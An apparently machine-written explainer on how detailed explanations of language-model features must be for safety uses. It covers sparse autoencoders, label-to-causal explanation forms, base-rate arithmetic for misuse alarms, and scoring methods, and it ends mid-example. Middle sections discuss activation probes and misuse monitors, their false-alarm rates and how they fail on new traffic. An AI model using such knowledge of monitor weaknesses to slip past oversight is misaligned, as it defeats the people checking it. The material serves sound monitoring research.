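# How detailed an explanation of a model's internal features must be to support safety decisions

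## Features, and the forms an explanation of one can take

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. A large language model is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers in it are set by training rather than by a programmer. Its developers can therefore watch every step of the arithmetic and still not know what a given step is for. Interpretability researchers pick out units inside the model and try to say what each one responds to and what it does. A unit they treat as representing something is called a feature.

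An explanation of a feature can be anything from a three-word tag to a tested account of cause and effect. An engineer may want to use one for safety decisions such as flagging text for review, auditing a model for hidden habits, changing its behaviour by switching a feature off, or declaring that it lacks a dangerous ability. A tag that is good enough for flagging text may be useless for declaring that an ability is absent. Extra detail helps only if it is true and someone can check it.

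### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that the model computes at one point while processing one input. Most layers contain thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the current list, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the list. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as active when its number is positive; other researchers set a higher threshold.

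Early attempts to explain models neuron by neuron ran into trouble. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers called such neurons polysemantic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that when Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. On this view, researchers should look for directions, each of which is a particular mixture of neuron activations.

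A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns such directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. An SAE rewrites an activation *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … , where *f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ·*x* + *c*ᵢ)

The encoder (the weights *w* and offsets *c*) computes how strongly each feature is present, which is the feature's activation *f*. Feature *i* adds its decoder direction *d*ᵢ, multiplied by its activation, to the sum, and *b* is a constant. Suppose that at some token *w*₁·*x* is 5.2 and *c*₁ is −1.2. Feature 1 then has an activation of 4.0 and contributes 4.0 × *d*₁. If *w*₂·*x* is 0.7 and *c*₂ is also −1.2, their sum is negative, so feature 2 contributes nothing. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size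 of the activations. The second penalty keeps nearly all features at zero on any one token, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse.

The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The features therefore missed up to 35 per cent of the variance, which even a careful explanation of them cannot cover.

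Researchers can test what a feature does by steering or ablation. Steering means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations and observing how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude started to identify itself as the bridge. Ablation means removing the feature's contribution and observing what changes. In one hand-picked prompt, about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer.

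Researchers are again disputing whether anyone needs the second network. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. By Cammarata's estimate, roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a judge model given only a neuron's description picked out the passages that activate the neuron with 95 per cent accuracy. The comparison was with random text, which is an easy test, and the paper acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic. In November, two researchers at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part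 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron adds the token "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so it seems to mix concepts if judged by its inputs but is simple if judged by its output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. As evidence against neurons, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. SAEs also have problems. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the features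 contributing most to an activation are the less interpretable and more redundant ones. The case for neurons looks much better than it did in 2023, though it is too early to settle the dispute. The outcome matters less than one might expect for how detailed an explanation must be, because a neuron and an SAE feature can both be described as a number times a direction, and the same forms of explanation fit either.

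### How language models came to write the explanations

People used to write these explanations by hand, after reading the passages on which a neuron was most active. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Each explanation was scored by how closely these predictions matched the real activations. The team did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. By OpenAI's count, a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and the vast majority scored poorly.

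OpenAI acknowledged that some neurons may behave in ways that no short explanation can capture, and that its explanations covered only what the input looked like when a neuron was active. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" fits both. Later systems kept the basic design and made it cheap. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of explaining a million SAE features at 200 dollars.

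### One invented feature in five forms

The feature in this example is invented. Suppose an SAE trained on a coding model yields a feature whose strongest examples all concern security holes. The explainer, the language model that writes the explanation, produces a **label**:

> software vulnerabilities

A label is at most a short phrase. Feldhus and Kopf give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical examples. From the label of the security-related feature, a reader can predict that the feature is inactive on recipes and active somewhere in a security bulletin. Most readers would also expect it to be active on C code with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of the memory it reserved. That guess is mostly wrong, and a reader couldn't tell that from the label. Templeton and colleagues used labels as a kind of "variable name" while searching millions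 of features for candidates worth a closer look, which seems about as much trust as a label deserves.

A **long description** has room for conditions and exceptions:

> This feature is active on prose about security flaws in software, such as advisories and patch notes, and on comments in source code that mention a flaw. It is only sometimes active on flawed code without such a comment. It is not active on text about locks, guards or other physical security.

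The reader can now predict that the feature will be inactive on many uncommented buffer overflows, and active on a harmless function if the line above reads "TODO: possible overflow". Anyone hoping to use the feature to catch flawed code needs to know about both errors.

Researchers arrive at sentences like these by testing cases that the strongest examples leave out. Templeton and colleagues did this for a real feature that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python function. The feature was also active on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not in English walking directions, so it did not respond to typos in general. It was active on division by zero and on invalid input to a function too, so "typos in code" was too narrow a description. They described it as responding to a broad variety of errors in code, and added that they had not shown that it covers every kind.

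A **structured description** replaces free prose with a small fixed vocabulary. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed one in which a *symbol* is an exact string, a *lexeme* is a word in all its grammatical forms, a *field* is a category of meaning, and a *context* restricts where the pattern counts. In their notation, with a bar for "or", the invented feature becomes:

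```
  @{:context security advisory:}([:field software flaw:])
| @{:context code comment:}([:field software flaw:])
| [:symbol strcpy:]
```

Strcpy is a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. The notation cannot express "sometimes", so whoever writes the description has to find out when the feature is active. The reader can then predict that the feature is active on strcpy even where the programmer has already checked the length, and inactive on an uncommented overflow with a different cause. The pattern also shows where in a text the feature is active. In an advisory, it is active on the words "buffer overflow" and not on the product's name beside them.

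Boggust and colleagues compared structured patterns with prose descriptions of features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The patterns were about as accurate as the prose and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two ways of generating prose. They also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a feature and one near miss that would not. On 9 of 12 features, the experts did at least as well with the patterns as with prose.

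The individual cases are more informative than that tally, since the study was small and used only features with accurate descriptions in both forms. One feature was active on variants of "expected to". Its prose description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation of future events, which is true of English but irrelevant to the feature. A participant relied on this addition and wrote a sentence, intended as a near miss, that activated the feature strongly. In another case, the pattern was too brief. It named only the days of the week, but the feature was active mainly when the day appeared in a full sentence, so participants wrote "Monday" and got a weak response.

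A structured description still needs a judge to decide whether, say, "memory corruption" belongs to the field of software flaws. An **executable explanation** does away with the judge:

```python
FLAWS = {"overflow", "injection", "vulnerability", "exploit"}

def predict(word, place):   # "advisory", "comment" or "code"
    if word in FLAWS and place == "advisory":
        return 8.0
    if word in FLAWS and place == "comment":
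        return 5.0
    if word == "strcpy":
        return 2.0
    return 0.0
```

The program also predicts how strongly the feature activates. An engineer who plans to raise an alarm whenever the feature exceeds 4 can see from the program that the alarm will never sound for strcpy in uncommented code. The program is cruder than the prose because it misses cases such as an advisory that mentions only "memory corruption", but anyone can find and count these misses by running it over a million files and comparing its output with the feature's real activations. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs like this for attention heads, the components that determine which other words a model draws on at each step.

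So far every form has dealt with when the feature is active. A **causal explanation** covers what produces the feature and what the feature changes downstream, and researchers test it by intervening:

Earlier layers produce the feature from words that name a flaw. Deleting a code comment that contains those words turns the feature off, but repairing the code under the comment does not. Steering the feature upward makes the model write more security warnings but does not make its code less safe. Ablating it removes the warnings, but the model still finds and exploits flaws as well as before.

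If someone ablates this feature to stop the model from writing exploits, the causal explanation predicts that the attempt will fail and do some harm, because the model will keep the skill but lose the warnings. A reader could not have learned this from the program above, even if the program were perfect. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. An explanation can be read as an observation that a neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to some concept, or as a claim about intervention, that the concept affects the model's behaviour through that neuron.

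Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on security vulnerabilities in code. When they held it at five times its maximum activation, Claude wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a string and never released the memory. They also found a code error feature. Turning it up on correct code led the model to produce an error message for a fault that did not exist, and turning it far down on faulty code led the model to give the result that the corrected code would have given.

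Causal explanations can also be short. Paulo and colleagues found no simple account of the inputs that activate one feature in Gemma 2 9B, but a phrase is enough to describe its effect, which is to make the model produce words related to reputation.

### Explaining a feature and describing an activation

All five forms explain one unit over all inputs, whereas a description of an activation says what is present in the model at one moment, across all units. When a model reads the word "overflow" in a code comment, the invented feature might be one of a few hundred active there, along with features for the programming language, the user's apparent skill or the tone of the request. A description of that activation could mention any of these and would hold only for that word in that file. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni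 and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that produces text of this kind.

Explanations of features and descriptions of single activations need different checks. An explanation of a feature implies a prediction about every new passage, so if it is wrong, new text will eventually show the error. Because a description of one activation makes no such predictions, testing it requires gathering evidence about that activation, for instance by changing the prompt slightly or examining the same activation with another tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did both for their case studies.

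## Stating the decision and the errors it can tolerate

Before anyone writes an explanation, an engineer can work out how much detail it needs by stating which actions are available, how bad each kind of mistake would be and how much avoidable loss is acceptable. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) says that anyone who builds alarms from a model's activations should state, among other things, what the alarm should detect, what counts as one case, how they chose the threshold and what burden an alarm imposes.

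### Three questions a decision may ask

The decision also determines what kind of fact the explanation must supply. Some decisions depend on what happens on typical inputs. For example, if a team uses the "software vulnerabilities" feature to sort each day's requests into urgent and ordinary, the feature's description must be right about most of the requests the team receives. The team can check this on a random sample.

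Other decisions depend on what happens if someone intervenes. A team that plans to ablate the feature needs a causal explanation to predict how the model will behave afterwards.

The most demanding decisions depend on what happens on every input in a stated range. Suppose a team wants to promise that the feature will be active on any request of under 1,000 words for an exploit. One counterexample breaks the promise, and a random sample can easily miss it, which matters more if users are searching for one. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability also has to hold for every input in its range.

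*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation for image classifiers, one that describes the effect of an intervention and one that gives a guarantee. Both involve erasing concepts, such as "harbour", from a classifier's activations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the model's answer, and a single test can show that the answer changes. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the answer the same whichever other concepts are erased. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to do this. Checking the guarantee directly would mean trying every combination of the other concepts, and 30 concepts have more than a billion combinations. The paper's method needs only one run of the model, but it assumes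 that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original answer. The paper gives some evidence for this assumption, but the guarantee depends on it, so the explanation has to include it.

### When an explanation is enough

Decision theory prices information by comparing how well someone can act with it and without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this to explanations. Let *X* be the full record that an explanation summarises. For a feature, that is its activation on all the inputs in question and, if the decision involves changing the feature, the results of changing it. Let *Z* be the explanation, *S* the unknown fact that determines how an action turns out, and *L*(*a*, *S*) the loss from taking action *a*. Write *a*_X for the action with the lowest expected loss given the record, and *a*_Z for the best action given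 only the explanation. The explanation is enough for the decision if

E[*L*(*a*_Z, *S*)] − E[*L*(*a*_X, *S*)] ≤ ε

where ε is the extra loss that the decision-maker will accept in exchange for a shorter text. Guo and colleagues count gains instead of losses and set no tolerance, but the left-hand side is their gap *R*_X − *R*_Z, where *R* is the best expected result that a given body of information allows. If *R*₀ is the best result without any information about the case at hand, then

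*R*_X − *R*₀ = (*R*_Z − *R*₀) + (*R*_X − *R*_Z)

The value of the full record equals the value of the explanation plus the value lost through what the explanation omits. An explanation can omit nearly everything about a feature and still pass if the omitted facts would not have changed the action. When a decision covers every input in a range, the lost value must stay within ε on the worst input, not just on average.

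The gap is never negative, because whoever writes the explanation works from the record, and an ideal reader with unlimited time could do without the explanation. Real readers want an explanation because they can't get through millions of activations, but they may also fail to use everything it contains. Guo and colleagues show this with a toy audit in which the reader saw between one and five of the most important SAE features and had to judge whether a model's training data included toxic comments. For an ideal reader, three features were enough, leaving a gap of only about 4 per cent of the available value. The actual reader, a language model standing in for a person, gained 2 percentage points of accuracy from three features and 4 points from five, so it still benefited from detail that was in principle redundant. We can therefore use the formula to show that an explanation contains enough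 information, but we need an experiment to find out whether its readers can use it.

### A misuse alarm, worked through

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant, and one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse. It uses the invented "software vulnerabilities" feature as an alarm. An engineer who has only the label raises the alarm whenever the feature is active. This catches 90 per cent of misuse but also gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless requests. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

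*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the rate of misuse, *t* the share of misuse caught and *f* the false-alarm rate. A million requests contain 100 attempts at misuse, of which the alarm catches 90. They also contain 999,900 harmless requests, which produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9 per cent.

The long description says that the feature is active on advisories, patch notes and comments about flaws. With this in hand, the engineer can add a rule that ignores requests which merely quote such text. Say that this cuts false alarms to 0.01 per cent. There are then about 100 false alarms per million requests, and 90 of 190 alarms are real, about 47 per cent. (The example generously assumes that the new rule misses no additional misuse.)

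Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Most people guess far too high on problems like this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

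Whether 0.9 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Let a review cost $1, a wrongly blocked user $50 and an undetected misuse $1,000, and assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Compared with having no alarm, the company gains or loses the following per million requests:

| Basis of the alarm | Alarms | Real alarms | Review every alarm | Block on every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
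| Label | 10,089 | 0.9% | +$79,900 | −$410,000 |
| Long description | 190 | 47% | +$89,800 | +$85,000 |

Suppose the long description is as good as the full record, and the company tolerates an avoidable loss of 2 cents a request, or $20,000 per million. For review, relying on the label loses about $9,900 per million, so the label is enough. For blocking, the best action given the label is to block nobody, which loses $85,000 and exceeds the tolerance. An engineer who trusted the label and blocked anyway would lose far more. Choosing the best action requires knowing the false-alarm rate, which a label doesn't contain. Labels also tend to obscure it, because explainers usually write them from the strongest examples. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that such names give a false sense of security, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text unrelated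 to the bridge.

The label's success at review also depends on reviews staying inexpensive and reviewers staying attentive. Axelsson considered a small computer installation that logs a million entries a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. At the label's 0.9 per cent, human reviewers would probably stop looking too.

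AI companies work around this by having a second model do the first review. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These closely resemble requests for help with defence, so the team penalised false alarms most heavily when choosing thresholds. The probe decides the clear cases alone and passes the rest, about 8 per cent, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars are wide. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, let their first stage flag freely because a flag leads only to a second check. The complete system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for its predecessor.

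Published detection rates need the same arithmetic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that catches 93.1 per cent of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5 per cent of benign conversations. If 1 in 10,000 conversations involved misuse and the probe flagged 5 per cent of ordinary traffic, about 0.2 per cent of its alarms would be real. The benign conversations were deliberately difficult, so the probe should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

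The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. Gao points out that if a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm during a task, a 5 per cent rate per chance becomes 40 per cent per task. A good overall score does not guarantee that a monitor will detect unsafe attempts at the chosen threshold. One monitor that Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning it scored a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92 per cent of the time. At the threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

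Low error rates also take a lot of data to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that an alarm's false-alarm rate is below α, an engineer needs at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α) independent harmless cases, even if none of them sets it off. That is about 300 cases for the label's 1 per cent and about 30,000 for the long description's 0.01 per cent, so the long description is worth having only if someone has the resources to check it.

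None of these monitors depends on a written explanation. On familiar traffic, their measured error rates matter more than an explanation would, but monitors can become less accurate when the traffic changes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and two of Gao's monitors, set to allow 10 per cent false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7 and 20 per cent on new cases. Knowing what a feature responds to may help an engineer anticipate such failures.

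### The case for brevity and the case for detail

Long explanations take time to read, and people use them badly. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), 125 online participants looked at photographs, marked which concepts from a list were present, and used those marks to predict which of four answers an image model had given.

| Concepts listed | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
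|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |

Participants given four times as many concepts took more than twice as long and predicted no better. Those who saw only example images got 60 per cent right in 11.6 seconds. When asked how many concepts they would like, 82 per cent of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent chose 64. The participants knew little about machine learning and had to judge every concept on the list, so the result may not apply to an auditor who can skim a paragraph. It is still evidence against assuming that readers absorb everything in an explanation.

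Each extra statement also adds a chance of error. If every statement in an explanation has a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, there is only about a 60 per cent chance that ten statements are all true. Readers may not notice the false ones. According to research cited in *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered to an AI's verdict raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so some of the benefit evidently didn't depend on which words were highlighted. The gains from longer explanations can be small even for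 a language model. Zhang and Wang found that asking for explanations of 60 words instead of 15 raised accuracy on a ranking test from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent.

The best argument for detail is that the writer of an explanation seldom knows what decision it will serve. A label written for sorting requests may end up in a proposal to block users. Guo and colleagues address this problem by comparing explanations across a class of decisions, using a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell. If someone could derive explanation B from explanation A alone, A is at least as useful as B to an ideal reader, whatever the decision. A true long description that contains the label is therefore at least as useful to that reader as the label alone.

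The theorem doesn't imply that a longer explanation is better. It can't be used to rank a page about the inputs that activate a feature against a phrase about what the feature does to the output, since neither follows from the other. The phrase could be more useful to someone about to steer the model.

Keeping the full record and writing a short explanation for each decision would address much of both arguments. Paulo and colleagues found that writing explanations is already cheap, but checking each one against the errors its decision can tolerate would probably cost more.

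### Explanatory virtues and where they conflict

Philosophers of science have long asked what makes one explanation better than another, independent of any particular decision. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies their answers to interpretability as a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data its author has seen. Precision is the expected logarithm of that probability if the explanation is true, which is high when the explanation rules out most possibilities. The label "software vulnerabilities" is imprecise because it doesn't settle whether uncommented flaws count. Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to data its author hasn't seen. Simplicity has several competing measures, including the number of things an explanation mentions,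 its length in bits and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

Accuracy and simplicity often conflict, since exceptions make a description truer and longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine the two in a virtue they call being hard to vary. An explanation has it if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

If a clause excluding locks and guards adds 60 bits to the description of the invented feature but raises the log-probability of the observed activations by 200 bits, it is worth including. A clause about advisories published on Tuesdays that also adds 60 bits should be left out if it raises the log-probability by only 3. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed bound on a model's performance, involve a similar tradeoff, because a tighter bound usually takes a longer proof. Broad scope can also conflict with consistency, as when physicists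 try to unite quantum mechanics with general relativity.

Accuracy can't be the only aim of an explanation. A full trace of a network's arithmetic on one input is causal and complete, but it is no shorter than the computation itself and can't be used to predict what the network will do on the next input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such a trace a valid but bad explanation. They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, and accept that researchers with different purposes will weigh the virtues differently.

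Safety decisions need a different weighting from the formula's. Accuracy doesn't weight inputs by how dangerous they are, so a clause about one request in a million barely raises it, and an explainer that maximised the formula would cut the clause. But if that request contains a working exploit and the feature fails to activate on it, the clause may matter more than the rest of the description, and an engineer who has written down the losses will keep it.

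## Writing a description that predicts when a feature is active

A team that only wants to sort text, like the company choosing which requests to review, needs a description that predicts when a feature is active. Researchers have tested whether longer descriptions predict this better.

### From activating text to a description

Most systems follow the design that OpenAI used for GPT-2. An explainer reads passages that activate the feature and writes a description of it. A scorer, which is a language model, then predicts the feature's activation on test passages using only the description. Researchers usually add passages that don't activate the feature. The scorer has to tell these from the activating ones, and some explainers read them too.

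*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings. The team ran two language models on 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each. For each feature, the explainer received the ten passages that activated it most strongly, along with their activation strengths. The prompt asked for a specific description in one or two sentences and told the explainer to say so if the pattern was unclear. For scoring, the team added ten random passages on which the feature was inactive.

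The choice of passages limits how detailed a description can usefully be, because an explainer can't describe exceptions in passages it hasn't read, even if it is allowed more words. An explainer that reads only the strongest examples tends to write a concise, specific description that misses weaker triggers, but if it reads examples of every strength, its description may become too broad. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied feature explanations in the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, report that the weaker examples make up more than 98 per cent of a feature's activations and look much noisier than the strongest ones.

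*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by using no example passages for the feature it explains. The team gives a language model a fixed request for an explanation. As the model reads it, they add the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, rescaled to suit the typical size of the activations there. They train the model's later layers on 12,000 to 48,000 features that already have explanations, then apply the model to new features. The best version, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with the existing explanation for 56 per cent of features in a strictly filtered sample. A model with 1 billion parameters agreed for about 15 per cent at an early layer. The existing explanations themselves came from example passages, so agreement with them doesn't establish that an explanation is right. A model trained on them will probably also copy their level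 of detail.

### Four scores and the errors they catch

Simulation is the score that OpenAI used for the neurons of GPT-2. For each token *i*, the scorer predicts an activation *p*ᵢ from the description. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations *a*ᵢ:

*r* = Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)(*a*ᵢ − *ā*) / √[Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² × Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²]

Here *p̄* and *ā* are the averages of the predictions and of the activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 means that the predictions are no better than chance. (Some teams predict one number per passage. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a score for each token, but their published prompt asks for one number per text.)

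Suppose the invented "software vulnerabilities" feature has activations of 0, 0, 8, 5 and 0 on five words, where the 8 comes from a security advisory and the 5 from a code comment. A scorer given only the description "active on words for flaws" might predict 0, 0, 10, 10 and 0. These predictions have a correlation of 0.96 with the activations, so a description that also gave the right strengths could raise the score by only 0.04. An engineer whose alarm sounds above 6 would still need the strengths, because the alarm would sound for the advisory but not for the comment.

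In detection, the scorer reads a mixture of passages and answers yes or no to whether each one activates the feature. The usual score is the average of the share of active passages that the scorer recognises and the share of inactive passages that it rejects, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Fuzzing applies the same idea to individual words. The scorer reads passages with certain words marked, some of them wrongly, and says whether the marked words fit the description.

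Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. The scorer rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it fits the description, and the researchers discard the doubtful 1s. They sort the remaining passages by the feature's activation and lower a threshold from the top, one step at a time. At step *j*, *P*ⱼ is the share of passages above the threshold that fit the description, and *R*ⱼ is the share of all fitting passages that are above it. The score is

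purity = Σⱼ (*R*ⱼ − *R*ⱼ₋₁) × *P*ⱼ

Suppose a feature has two triggers and its description mentions only one. If four passages that activate the feature, ranked from strongest to weakest, alternate between the triggers, starting with the unmentioned one, purity is 0.5. If the two strongest passages both contain the mentioned trigger, purity is 1, although the description misses half of what activates the feature. Explainers usually work from the strongest passages, so the second case is probably common.

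The four scores respond differently to descriptions that are too narrow or too broad:

| Score | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Lowers the score, because the scorer predicts 0 where the feature is active | Often costs little |
| Detection | Lowers the score | Lowers it only if some inactive test passages fit the description |
| Fuzzing | Lowers the score | Lowers it only if some wrongly marked words fit the description |
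| Purity | Lowers the score if the missed passages are among the strongest | Lowers it only if some passages fit the description but activate the feature weakly or not at all |

None of the four scores reliably catches a description that is too broad. Boggust and colleagues note that detection, fuzzing and purity give high scores even to slightly broad descriptions, and Puri and colleagues say that simulation tends to favour broad ones. For example, Puri and colleagues found a feature that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt", which still had a high purity score. A fifth score, clarity, exposed the problem. To measure it, a language model writes new passages from the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random text does. Passages about ordinary belts did not activate it more. However, clarity can miss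 a description that is too narrow, because such a description scores well if everything it suggests activates the feature. A team worried about false alarms should therefore look at clarity, and one worried about missed cases should look at detection.

Random test passages cause a further problem when a feature is rare. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and on almost nothing else. It may never be active in a random sample. A scorer can then get every answer right by always predicting that the feature is inactive, even if the description leaves out Los Angeles.

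Yes-or-no scores also don't measure whether a description gets activation strength right. Zhang and Wang invented 80 features for which they knew the correct description, and gave each one a false description that swapped the strong trigger with the weaker one. With scores based on yes-or-no answers, the correct description scored higher than the false one for at most 22 features. With a score based on predicted strengths, grouped into levels, it scored higher for 67. With Zhang and Wang's own test, in which the scorer puts passages in order of activation, it scored higher for all 80.

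### Does a longer description predict better?

The small gain from longer explanations mentioned earlier comes from this ranking test. Zhang and Wang told an explainer to describe each of 2,240 features from 28 SAEs in at most 15, 30 or 60 words, based on the 20 passages that activated the feature most strongly. The scorer then read three other passages, one from each of three bands of activation, and tried to rank them by activation. An answer counted only if the whole order was right, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

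| Words requested | Words written, on average | Rankings correct |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

The explainer overran the shortest limit and used little more than half of the longest, so the experiment compares descriptions of 23 and 35 words. The roughly 12 extra words added 2.9 percentage points. The experiment can't show how much a full paragraph would add or how much a three-word label would lose. A team that only needs to sort text could reasonably do without the 2.9-point gain.

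The features that contribute most to a model's activations are harder to explain, and longer descriptions did not solve this problem. Zhang and Wang measured a feature's contribution by dividing its activation at each token by the sum of all the features' activations, then averaging this share over all tokens. This is different from how often the feature is active. Descriptions of the top quarter of features by this measure did worse than those of the other features at every length, by 4.5, 4.1 and 4.8 percentage points. The gap also remained in a separate test that compared features active about equally often.

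A stronger explainer didn't remove the gap either. On six SAEs, the gap was 11.3 points when Mistral-7B, a small model, was both explainer and scorer, and 18.8 points when GPT-5.6 Sol filled both roles. The dominant features may have no single pattern that a sentence could describe. If so, the solution would be several descriptions or better features.

Length also doesn't distinguish good descriptions from bad ones written under the same instructions. Among dominant features, descriptions of the well-explained ones averaged 22.3 words and scored 83 per cent on the ranking test, while descriptions of the badly explained ones averaged 23.9 words and scored 43 per cent. An explainer may write slightly more when it can't find the pattern.

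Van der Ben and colleagues repeated their comparison of two explainers with a cap of ten words per description, because one explainer tended to write more than the other. The cap lowered both explainers' simulation scores on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, but had little effect on Pythia-160M, which is about 50 times smaller. The paper contradicts itself about detection scores on Apertus-8B. According to the text, they also fell, but according to the chart's caption, the cap had minimal effect on them.

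The larger model's features may be more complicated and need more words, but the SAEs also differed in size, with 65,536 features for Apertus and 16,384 for Pythia. Simulation scores also vary a good deal with the sample of passages. The two studies suggest that cutting descriptions to ten words can make them less predictive for some models, and that allowing more than about 25 words improves prediction little when the word limit is the only change.

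### An exception and a list, worked through

The content of the extra words matters much more. Suppose a detection test for the label "software vulnerabilities" uses 20 passages on which the feature is active and 20 on which it isn't. Ten of the inactive passages contain flawed code with no comment on the flaw. The other ten are texts such as recipes and match reports.

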